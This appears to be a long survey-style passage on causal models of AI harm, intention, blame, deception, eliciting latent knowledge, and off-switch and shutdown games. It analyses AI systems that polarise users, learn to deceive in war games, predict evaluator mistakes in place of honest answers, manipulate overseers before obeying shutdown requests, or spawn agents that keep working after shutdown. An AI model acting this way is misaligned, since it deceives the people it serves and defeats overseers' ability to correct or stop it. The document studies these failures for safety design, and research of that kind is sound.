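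The rival measure is also harder to compute, because it requires a search over alternative actions and over sets of variables to hold fixed. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and his co-authors expect most practical models to be small enough for this to be manageable. That may be true of a model of a legal dispute over one crash, but the drug-dose model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

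### Adding up harm across people

A company with a million users needs to know the total harm as well as the harm to each user. The simplest method is to add up every user's expected harm. If h is 0.5 for each user, showing polarising posts to all million users causes a total expected harm of 500,000.

Adding up harm across a population ignores who is harmed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random, while the other harms only members of one disadvantaged group. Most people would judge the two policies differently. To account for this, they propose listing in advance the groups that need protection and adding a penalty if the average harm in any of them exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount.

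They also question whether one should weight each harm by its actual probability. Suppose a car that drives at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash on each trip, and a car that drives at 80% of the limit has half that risk. If death is bad enough, minimising expected harm favours the slower car, but most people would buy the faster one. A rule that treats very small probabilities as zero would match their choice. People also sometimes exaggerate small risks. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died as a result. A rule that copies such choices may be a bad guide for a manufacturer, even if it describes people well, because a one-in-a-million risk per trip means about 1,000 deaths over a billion trips.

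### The statisticians' dispute

These measures all depend on how the same person would have fared under a different action, and statisticians disagree about whether decisions should depend on that. Mueller and Pearl judge a medical treatment by its probability of benefit (that the patient will recover only if treated) and its probability of harm (that the patient will recover only if untreated). They narrow the bounds on these probabilities by combining experiments with records of which treatment patients received when they or their doctors could choose. The choice may carry information about a patient's health that can't be learned from the experiment alone.

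Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They would treat a patient whenever treatment raises the chance of recovery for people with the same known characteristics. This rule produces more recoveries than any other rule based on the same information. Their main objection is ethical, since fewer people recover whenever concern about harm leads to a different decision.

Suppose treatment 2 is the only one available. Beckers and colleagues read Mueller and Pearl as suggesting the rule "treat if the probability of benefit exceeds 1 + λ times the probability of harm". Those probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10, so a doctor with a λ above 3 would treat nobody, and 50 of every 100 patients would survive instead of 80. With a λ of zero, the rule is the same as Dawid and Senn's.

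Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is a fact about how a patient would have responded to a treatment they did not receive, unless the world is fully deterministic. Even if there is such a fact, they argue, doctors usually get only a range for the probability of harm, and it is unclear how to use that range. Sarvet and Stensrud agree and extend the argument to decisions with more than two treatments or outcomes.

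Defenders of counterfactual harm reply that more matters than the number of recoveries. Beckers and his co-authors give the example of a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs. Counting survivors favours the killing, but measuring harm against everyone's current health does not, because it distinguishes killing one person from failing to save five. The example shows that some decisions should depend on how people come to die, but it doesn't show how much extra weight a doctor should give to harm when all the patients are ill and any of them might benefit.

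More recent debate concerns whether such preferences are consistent. In 2025 Gelman and Mikhaeil gave a Russian roulette example in which a player must choose between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. Suppose that surviving counts only if the other option would have been fatal, and counts half as much for the safer option. If the two outcomes are independent, the more dangerous option scores 5/6 × 1/7, or 5/42, and the safer one scores half of 6/7 × 1/6, or 3/42. A player who follows this rule would therefore choose the more dangerous option. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that such preferences violate the standard axioms of rational choice.

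Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the preferences by applying the same numbers to a judge's bail decision. About 83% of defendants would avoid rearrest if released, and about 86% would if the judge demanded cash bail. A judge might still prefer release because they worry more about people whom bail would push into crime than about people whom it would keep out of crime. Koch et al. also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms when stated over complete descriptions of what would happen under every option, and violate them only when stated over actual outcomes alone.

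In 2026, Sawant and Stensrud raised the related objection that preferences of this kind can be circular, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. Koch and colleagues agree that this can happen when an option's value depends on which other options are available. The harm-penalised utility avoids such cycles if the baseline stays fixed, because each action then has a single score whatever the alternatives.

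Consistency doesn't answer the objection that fewer people may recover, and it doesn't make harm easier to measure. Koch and Imai showed in 2025 that outcome data can identify the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. A penalty for harm doesn't have this form because it depends on two outcomes together. This limitation affects the recommender's decision only when λ is between 0.125 and 0.15, because polarising posts clearly leave far more users worse off than better off. It matters much more for a treatment that 60% of patients survive, compared with 50% of those left untreated. Those survival rates are consistent with the treatment harming nobody, but also with it harming 40% of patients and saving another 50%.

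## Telling intended harm from side effects

The measures of harm described so far ignore whether the agent gains anything from the harm. A designer who wants to prevent the harm needs to know this, because an agent that gains from a harm will tend to find another way to cause it when one way is blocked. A harm that is only a side effect may disappear after a small change.

Suppose the company bans polarising posts, but the recommender can also send notifications that draw users into arguments. With notifications, 30% of the people who see neutral posts become polarised, instead of the usual 10%. In the original example, this raises expected clicks from 0.325 to 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.375, so an optimal system sends the notifications. In the version where users click on 30% of neutral posts and 40% of polarising ones whatever their opinions, expected clicks stay at 0.30 with or without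 notifications, so the system has no incentive to polarise users.

### The shared test

The main formal definitions of intention build on the idea that an effect is the agent's reason for its choice if another action would have done at least as well had the effect been guaranteed anyway.

If the recommender's users were going to become just as polarised whatever it showed them, neutral posts would earn 0.45 expected clicks and polarising posts 0.40, so the system would have no reason to show polarising posts. It therefore intends its effect on opinion. In the version where opinions don't affect clicks, neutral posts would earn 0.30 under the same assumption and polarising posts 0.40. The system would still choose polarising posts, so the polarisation is a side effect.

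Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, state the test for any set of variables. An agent intends to affect O by choosing action a if some set Y that includes O satisfies

E_a[U] ≤ max_a′ E_a′[U_Y_a]

and no smaller part of Y does. Here Y_a is the value that Y would have under a, and a′ ranges over a *reference set* of alternative actions.

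The larger set Y accounts for agents with several reasons for acting. In one example, Louis plants a bomb because he gains from both Rufus's death and Sibella's. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so neither death passes the test alone. The two deaths pass together, so he intends both. If he gained only from Rufus's death, that death would pass alone, and the ban on unnecessary variables would exclude Sibella's.

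Whether an effect counts as intended can depend on the reference set, the alternative actions with which the chosen action is compared. Suppose a philanthropist, Daniel, picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic equally, and either programme has a small overhead. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. Compared with the other programme, he intends to support only schools, because the other programme would have supported more clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of reference set to the modeller, but suggest using the default action or including the action society regards as moral. Choosing a baseline for harm raises the same difficulty.

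### Where the definitions disagree

Intending to affect a variable is different from intending a particular outcome. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require an intended outcome to be the best one possible for that variable.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to this addition. They imagine a recommender that earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot make this happen. Because this is the best possible outcome, the rule implies that the system intends it and does not intend awake users to watch. They instead hold the outcome fixed only in particular settings of the background factors, and in no more of them than the alternative needs to do equally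 well. They prove that, under this definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision actually causes that outcome according to its own model of the world.

The original recommender's polarising posts change the opinions of 50% of users, but only a quarter of these, the ones whose random number is from 7 to 11, would click on a neutral post if polarised but not if moderate. Under this finer definition, the system therefore intentionally polarises 12.5% of users, and the other changes of opinion are side effects. This is odd, because the system can't tell the two groups apart. The coarser finding that the system intends to affect opinion seems more useful for deciding how to redesign it.

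Carey calls the usual test *additive intent* because it adds the effect to the alternative, which lacks it. He adds a second test, *subtractive intent*, which removes the effect from the chosen policy and checks whether that policy would then do no better than the alternative. The recommender passes this test too, because polarising posts would earn 0.275 if opinions stayed as they are under neutral posts, less than the 0.325 that neutral posts earn.

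The two tests can disagree when people's opinions affect which posts they like. Each table row after the first changes one thing in the original example.

| Change to the example | Clicks, polarising posts | Clicks, neutral posts | Neutral posts, opinions as after polarising ones | Polarising posts, opinions as after neutral ones | Additive intent | Subtractive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
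| None | 0.400 | 0.325 | 0.450 | 0.275 | Yes | Yes |
| Polarised users click on 60% of polarising posts | 0.460 | 0.325 | 0.450 | 0.285 | No | Yes |
| Moderate users click on 32% of polarising posts | 0.428 | 0.325 | 0.450 | 0.338 | Yes | No |
| Clicks are 30% and 40% whatever the opinion | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | No | No |

In the second row, the system would show polarising posts to people who were going to be polarised anyway, because such people like them, but it would switch to neutral posts if it lost its influence on opinion. In the third row, it would keep showing polarising posts even without that influence. A designer therefore needs the subtractive test to find out whether blocking the effect on opinion would change the system's choice.

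Subtractive intent is similar to an instrumental control incentive but stricter, because removing the effect must lower the chosen policy's score to the alternative's level, while any change in the score is enough for the incentive. In the earlier example where polarising users reduces the system's clicks, the incentive exists but neither kind of intent does. Additive intent can also exist without the incentive. This would happen if users of either opinion clicked on 40% of polarising posts and neutral posts worked as in the original example. The effect on opinion would not change the clicks from polarising posts, so there would be no incentive. But if users were going to be just as polarised anyway, neutral posts would earn 0.45, more than the 0.40 from polarising posts, so there would be additive intent. The graph cannot show these differences, because the same test applies to both intent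 and the incentive. Ward and colleagues and Carey prove that intent is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive.

These definitions cover only what lawyers call direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. By their definition, he does not intend to destroy the car. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths when someone bombs a plane to collect insurance on it. A harm is therefore not excused just because it was a side effect.

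### Beliefs and the true model

Ward and colleagues argue that the diagram in an intention test should represent what the agent believes, whereas a harm calculation should use the true model. In the old philosophical example they use, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man did not intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

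Suppose a recommender learns only from records of posts and clicks, and represents nothing about users except how often they click. In the true model, its posts get more clicks because they polarise people, but the recommender's own model has no variable for opinion, so it cannot intend to change opinions.

Because a trained system's beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also give a *behavioural* definition. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it would change its policy were that outcome guaranteed. As before, the set of outcomes and settings must be as small as possible. An observer can apply this definition without knowing the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses optimally after every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain in utility.

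The recommender with no information about opinions does not meet the first condition, because its policy stays fixed until someone retrains it. Any behavioural intention to polarise would therefore belong to the training process rather than the finished policy.

### Blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention. The *degree of blameworthiness* of an action a for an outcome, relative to an alternative a′, is

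max{0, P(outcome | a) − P(outcome | a′)} × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

where N sets how much weight cost gets as an excuse (the larger N, the less the weight), and the extra cost is zero if a′ costs no more than a. The overall degree is the highest figure for any alternative.

For the recommender, polarising posts raise the chance of polarisation by 0.5. If the modeller takes into account the 0.075 clicks lost by switching to neutral posts, and sets N to 0.3, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If the modeller ignores the lost clicks, it is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 in the version where the polarisation is a side effect.

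The probabilities need not be the agent's own. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warning about heart patients may sincerely believe it is safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. By the same reasoning, a company that never measured its users' opinions could not plead ignorance.

The formula works less well for groups. If each of many fishermen rightly expects the others to overfish, none of them can do much to save the fish stock, so each gets little blame for its collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest also assessing the fishermen as a single agent, but leave open how to divide the blame among them.

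### Tests on trained systems

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In earlier experiments by other researchers, an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run to the end. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect the coin, which suggests that it intended to do so. A full test would also have to check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible.

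They also tried the definition on the language model GPT-4. They gave it a prompt, added words that made some outcome certain, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

- A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it intended to get the user medical help.
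- Under an instruction to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple.
- In another version, the prompt stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", and after the user said it, towards "banana". This is the pattern one would expect from an intended means to an end.

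The method can also go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, like the driver who did not recognise his uncle. Or the added sentence may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. The sentence was supposed to fix only whether the user knew how to make the explosive, but under either explanation it also affected GPT-4's decision in another way.

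This problem affects the other conversations too, because a sentence that makes an outcome certain also gives the model new information. Ward and colleagues present the conversations as demonstrations and do not report how often GPT-4 gives the same replies when prompts are repeated or reworded.

### Deception

Intention is one part of a definition of deception that Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt proposed in 2023. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if

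- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the claim, and it is false;
- S does not believe the claim.

Under this behavioural definition, T believes a claim if T acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the claim was false. T therefore has no belief about any claim that would not affect its decision.

Their example is a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, then T sees that move and decides whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone. S scores 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

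In one equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S scores 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. Over both types, S averages 2.9, compared with 2.8 if it defended only when strong. If T never attacked, defending only when strong would average 3, so S intends to prevent an attack. When S is weak, T acts as if S were strong, which S knows is false. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T.

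Sahbane and colleagues trained S in this game and in a second one, where T bets on a number that only S sees. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten, S can gain more by getting T to bet on a wrong number. Without any safeguard, S learned to deceive in both games.

Sahbane and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first removed S's influence on T's decision during training. S became honest in the war game but learned nothing in the second game, where it can only score by influencing T. The second remedy, called *shielding*, checked each candidate policy for deception in every possible setting and rejected the deceptive ones. With shielding, S learned the best honest policy in both games. Both games are small, with one round and a fixed policy for T. Sahbane and colleagues warn that checking every setting may be infeasible in larger problems. Shielding must also start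 from a policy known to be safe.

### Getting a system to report what it knows

A system can also be dishonest without intending to influence anyone. In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or how to train a system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes this problem using causal influence diagrams and proves a limit on what training can guarantee.

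The paper distinguishes truthful answers, which are true, from honest answers, which are the ones the system itself considers most likely. If a football referee relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time, and the linesman makes a mistake, the referee's call is honest but not truthful.

Developers usually cannot see a system's beliefs, so they reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and the system learns to predict the labels. If every label in training is right, a system that reports its own best judgement and one that predicts the engineer's judgement get the same score. They differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, which the honest system calls faulty and the other, an *evaluation simulator*, calls correct.

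The main theorem generalises this example. It assumes that

- the reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions, but would make some in other conditions;
- the training is *indifferent* between all agents that perform optimally in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

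Such training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. In the proof, the honest agent gets utility from giving true answers, while the simulator gets it from agreeing with the evaluator. Both utilities favour the same policies during training, so the training does not select for one agent over the other.

A second, stronger theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent is dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward. If the agent cannot predict the mistakes, honesty may still be the best policy.

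The paper also has a more encouraging theorem, which applies to tasks where the answer affects only the reward. If a system is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its honest answers are true, so correct feedback rewards honesty during training. The difficulty is making honesty carry over to questions nobody can check.

The impossibility result does not rule out that the same training produces an honest agent, and it gives no probability for either outcome. According to the abstract, the result covers any feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour, but the theorem also assumes indifference. A learning algorithm might favour honest agents, though developers would need evidence of this before relying on it. They might also use interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings, to reward honesty more directly. The analysis also assumes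 that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If they don't, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something missing from the system's model.

An evaluation simulator is not necessarily deceptive by the 2023 definition. If its utility depends on matching a judgement that its answer cannot change, it gains nothing by influencing what the evaluator believes or does. It therefore does not intend to influence anyone's decision, even when it gives an answer it considers false, so a check for deception could miss it.

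### Objections to ascribing intentions

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has warned against anthropomorphising AI systems with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". Ward and colleagues reply that a behavioural definition gives "intends" a precise, testable meaning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* similarly represents a system's beliefs as a causal model, without claiming that the system has a mind or is conscious. Ward and colleagues' reply seems sufficient for a designer, who mainly needs to know how the system would behave if the effect were certain or blocked, but it would not settle whether the system deserves moral blame.

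Another objection is that the behavioural definition covers too much. Ward and colleagues accept that it may ascribe intent to anything that adapts its policy after an intervention, and say that it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a utility maximiser. A further objection is that their GPT-4 conversations compare replies instead of policies. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, which does not change even when someone rewires the heater. But because it stops heating a room that somebody else has already warmed, the same comparison would suggest that it intends to warm the room.

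Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is different because it adapts to new information in the prompt across many kinds of task, which makes it roughly the kind of agent their theorem covers. They concede that it is unclear how far language models use a causal model in this way. Changing what the model's replies achieve would give better evidence, as rewiring the heater does for the thermostat. The "monkey" conversation comes closest to this, because the prompt changed what it would take to make the user say "banana", and GPT-4 changed its tactics to match.

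## Adding a human overseer or other agents

In most of the examples so far, one agent makes decisions and everyone else behaves in a fixed way. In the war game, however, whether a weak S should defend depended on how T would respond, and T's best response depended on when S defended. To predict what either player will do, a modeller has to consider both policies together. The same problem arises when an AI system works alongside other AI systems, or under a person who can switch it off.

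### Causal games

In Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, each decision and utility belongs to a particular agent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines a *causal game* as a multi-agent influence diagram in which every arrow except the information links represents a causal relationship.

With several agents, there is often no policy that is best for one agent whatever the others do. The usual prediction is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of policies such that, for every agent i and every alternative policy π̂ⁱ,

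E[Uⁱ] under (πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≥ E[Uⁱ] under (π̂ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ)

where Uⁱ is the agent's total utility and π⁻ⁱ stands for the other agents' policies.

In one example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. An automated hiring system's only information about the worker is whether they went. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The game has three kinds of equilibrium.

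| Who goes to university | Whom the system hires | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone who did not go | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | Everyone who went, and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Everybody | Everyone who went, and at most 60% of any others | 3.5 |

In the last row, a lazy worker gets 3 by going to university and at most 3 by staying away, so even lazy workers have no reason to stay away. The same diagram and numbers, with perfectly rational agents, are therefore consistent with nobody, some people or everybody going to university. A modeller can either report only what is true in every equilibrium, for example that the worker's expected utility is between 3.5 and 5, or look for a reason to rule out some equilibria.

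### Ruling out equilibria

Another of their examples shows how this can work with two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders, and robot two keeps the warehouse tidy. Robot one earns 5 for a quick delivery and 2 for a slow one, but when it moves quickly, it breaks something a third of the time and loses 3. Robot two sees how robot one moves and then decides whether to patrol. Patrolling repairs any damage, but half the time it stops robot one from completing its order. Robot two earns 6 if everything ends up in good repair and loses 1 if it patrols.

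| Robot one | Robot two | Robot one's expected utility | Robot two's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Patrols | 1.5 | 5 |
| Quick | Does not patrol | 4 | 4 |
| Slow | Patrols | 1 | 5 |
| Slow | Does not patrol | 2 | 6 |

In one equilibrium, robot two patrols however robot one moves, so robot one moves quickly. In another, robot two patrols only if robot one moves quickly, so robot one moves slowly. The first equilibrium is less plausible, because if robot one moved slowly, robot two would do better not to patrol. *Subgame perfection* rules it out by requiring every agent's policy to be a best response in each self-contained later part of the game, including parts the agents never reach.

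*Trembling-hand perfection*, another refinement, requires each policy to remain a best response under at least one pattern of very rare mistakes by the agents.

Neither refinement gives a single prediction for the job market. That game has no self-contained later part, because the hiring system cannot tell which kind of worker it faces. The equilibrium where everybody goes to university also survives rare mistakes if most of the people who skip university by mistake are lazy, because the system is then right to reject them.

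These predictions also assume that every agent knows the game's probabilities and payoffs and chooses a best response. Hammond and colleagues' framework allows weaker assumptions, for example that each agent comes close to its best result. That assumption seems more realistic for trained systems, but it usually leaves more possible outcomes.

### Changes before and after agents fix their policies

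Suppose a government sends every worker to university. The effect depends on whether the firm can adjust its hiring system in response.

If the firm chooses its policy before learning of the change, the change is a *post-policy* intervention. In the equilibrium where nobody went to university, the system has never evaluated a graduate, so its policy might be to hire all of them or none. The worker's expected utility could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. If the firm learns of the change before it chooses a policy, the change is a *pre-policy* intervention. The firm then hires everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 3.5.

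In a diagram with mechanism variables, a post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable, while a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose their policies, not on the order in which they move. For trained systems, it often depends on whether anyone retrains the other systems after the change. A test that changes one system without retraining the others may not predict well what happens once they adapt.

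Multiple equilibria also make harm harder to measure, because a modeller has to decide which equilibrium the agents would have reached under the baseline. Hammond and colleagues recompute every policy for the counterfactual case by default, but acknowledge that this can discard information about the policies the agents actually used.

The graphical tests for incentives do not yet cover these complications. Carey notes that treating part of the environment as a rival agent could rule out some incentives that the single-agent tests allow, because an equilibrium restricts what the rival can do. Treating it this way could also create incentives that those tests rule out, if the rival responds to the agent's policy in ways the original graph does not show. He leaves a full analysis to future work.

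### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that decides whether to let a human switch it off. The robot can act without consulting the human (for instance by disabling the switch), switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human decide. Its objective is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

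Suppose the action is worth 1 to the human with probability 0.6, and −2 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and stopping is worth 0. If the human always judged correctly, deferring would be worth 0.6, because the human would allow every good action and stop every bad one. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 2 × 0.4 × e = 0.6 − 1.4e

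This is better than stopping if e is below about 0.43. The next table shows what happens when the robot is more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Deferring is best if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.20 | 0.60 − 1.40e | 43% of the time |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 − 1.10e | 18% of the time |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 − 1.01e | 2% of the time |

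The more confident the robot is that an action is good, the more often it expects the human to block a good action by mistake, and the less often it expects the human to catch a bad one. A robot that is certain expects to gain nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge. These expectations depend on the robot's own confidence, which may be misplaced. If the robot is 99% sure of something false, it will override a human who errs 5% of the time, even though the human most needs the switch when the robot is confidently wrong.

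A robot can also be too uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance, because such a robot readily defers but becomes too inefficient to be useful.

Treating the human as a player can also produce several equilibria, even though both players want the same thing. Suppose the human's policy is to switch the robot off whenever it defers. A robot that is 60% confident then gains nothing by deferring, so it may as well stop. Because the robot never defers, the human's policy is never applied and doesn't lower the payoff, so neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium, because if the robot did defer, the human would do better to allow good actions.

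All of this depends on the robot sharing the human's goal. The delivery robot described earlier knew exactly what it was scored on, so it had nothing to learn from the person at the switch.

### Shutdown games

The robot in the off-switch game cannot influence the human's judgement, but a more capable system might. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore add an earlier decision, in which the system can affect what the human will ask for. Their model contains the path

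D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is the system's earlier decision, H is the human's request, D₂ is the system's response and U is the human's utility. S records whether the system and any other agents it has created have actually shut down. Because S is separate from D₂, the model covers cases where the system tries to shut down but cannot, and cases where the human shuts it down directly.

Carey's thesis calls such models *shutdown games*, although formally they have only one agent. The human's request is an ordinary variable that can follow any rule, so the models need no equilibrium concept.

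The main example is a chatbot. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to the half of its users who benefit from it and −1 to the other half, who would be better off stopping. Shutting down is worth 0. The chatbot can manipulate users, which reverses what they ask for, and it can then obey the request or do the opposite.

| | Obeys | Does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Does not manipulate | 0.5 | −0.5 |
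| Manipulates | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down if the human requests it. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where 0 stands for shutdown. Because this is an intervention, it also covers situations in which the human would not in fact have made the request.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down, given what the human can see. A vigilant human may also request it when there is no need.
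- **Caution:** shutting down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level that the modeller chooses.

They prove that if all three hold, the human's expected utility is at least zero. The proof works case by case over what the human might see before making a request. If continuing is expected to be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human requests shutdown and the obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. Either way, the human's expected utility is at least as high as if the system always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

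The theorem is about averages, although the thesis describes it as a guarantee that the system will not harm the overseer. Suppose a system raises its overseer's utility by 1 in nine cases out of ten and lowers it by 5 in the tenth, and the overseer cannot tell the cases apart. Continuing is worth 0.4 on average, so a vigilant overseer need not intervene, and all three conditions can hold. The expected counterfactual harm compared with shutting down is still 0.5.

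### Why each condition is needed

Without obedience, a correct request may achieve nothing, even if the system has a response incentive on it.

Without vigilance, obedience can make things worse. The chatbot that manipulates its users and then obeys them has an expected value of −0.5, because it continues only with the users it harms.

Without caution, a system can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a hospital's power supply, leaving the hospital 5 units worse off if the system keeps running and 10 units worse off if it is shut down. A vigilant overseer would be right to leave it running, but the hospital would still be worse off than before the takeover.

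A system that knows what people want may not need to obey them. Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever it should, whatever the human says. The chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask is an example, because it continues with exactly the users who benefit, and it scores 0.5. Combined with caution, shutdown alignment also guarantees an expected utility of at least zero.

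The drawback appears when people change their minds. If users came to care only about being obeyed, that chatbot would score −1, while shutting down would still score 0. Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that a system should be *non-obstructive*, meaning roughly that if people's preferences changed, they would still be no worse off than with shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change of preferences and behaviour that preserves vigilance. A system that only predicts what people want is not guaranteed to be non-obstructive in this way.

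### Which algorithms meet the conditions

Carey and Everitt compare four methods for designing such a system:

- **Utility indifference** pays the system a compensating reward if it receives a shutdown request, so that it gains nothing by preventing or provoking one.
- **Causal indifference** scores the system on two imagined cases, one with a request and one without, and ignores its influence on which of them occurs.
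- **Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning** has the system maximise the human's utility while learning what that utility is. The off-switch game is a small case of this.
- **Constrained optimisation** is their own proposal. The system maximises its reward using only policies that meet all three conditions.

| Method | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only for requests that actually occur, and only if the system is still able to obey | Assumed | Assumed |
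| Causal indifference | Yes, if some policy is obedient | Assumed | Assumed |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Constrained optimisation | Yes, if some policy meets all three conditions | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

A system with utility indifference plans as if no shutdown request will come. It may therefore create other agents that keep working after it shuts down. Causal indifference avoids this because the system must also do well in the imagined case where it receives a request.

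Neither kind of indifference gives the system a reason to keep the human well informed. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating an operator raises the system's score even if the operator's request stays the same. Both methods then produce a system that manipulates the operator and obeys the resulting request. The human's expected utility is −0.25, which is lower than if the system were shut down.

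Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fails in a different way. In another example, a person has one of three preferences, and the system believes that manipulation predictably distorts the person's report of their preference. It manipulates the person and corrects for the distortion. The person's expected utility is more than 2/3 if the system is right about the distortion, but −2/3 if it is wrong. It would be 2/3 in both cases if the system left the person alone and followed the report.

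### The overseer's vigilance

Vigilance is the weak point of the guarantee, because it depends on a person as well as on the system. Two of the methods in the table assume it. Constrained optimisation ensures it, but only if the system knows when the human should request shutdown, which depends on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance and caution are "value-laden" in this sense. A designer who knew the true utility function could build a system to maximise it directly and would have much less need for a shutdown request. Shutdown requests are also meant to protect people when designers get the utility function wrong, so Carey and Everitt do not consider a method that requires the correct one satisfactory.

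Carey and Everitt see the definition more as a target for methods that need less information. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer, or developers could train the system to explain the consequences of its plans. Indifference methods might reduce the incentive to lie, and interpretability tools might detect lies. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short because their theorem requires vigilance with probability one. They leave open how close to one the probability must be for the system to be safe enough in practice.

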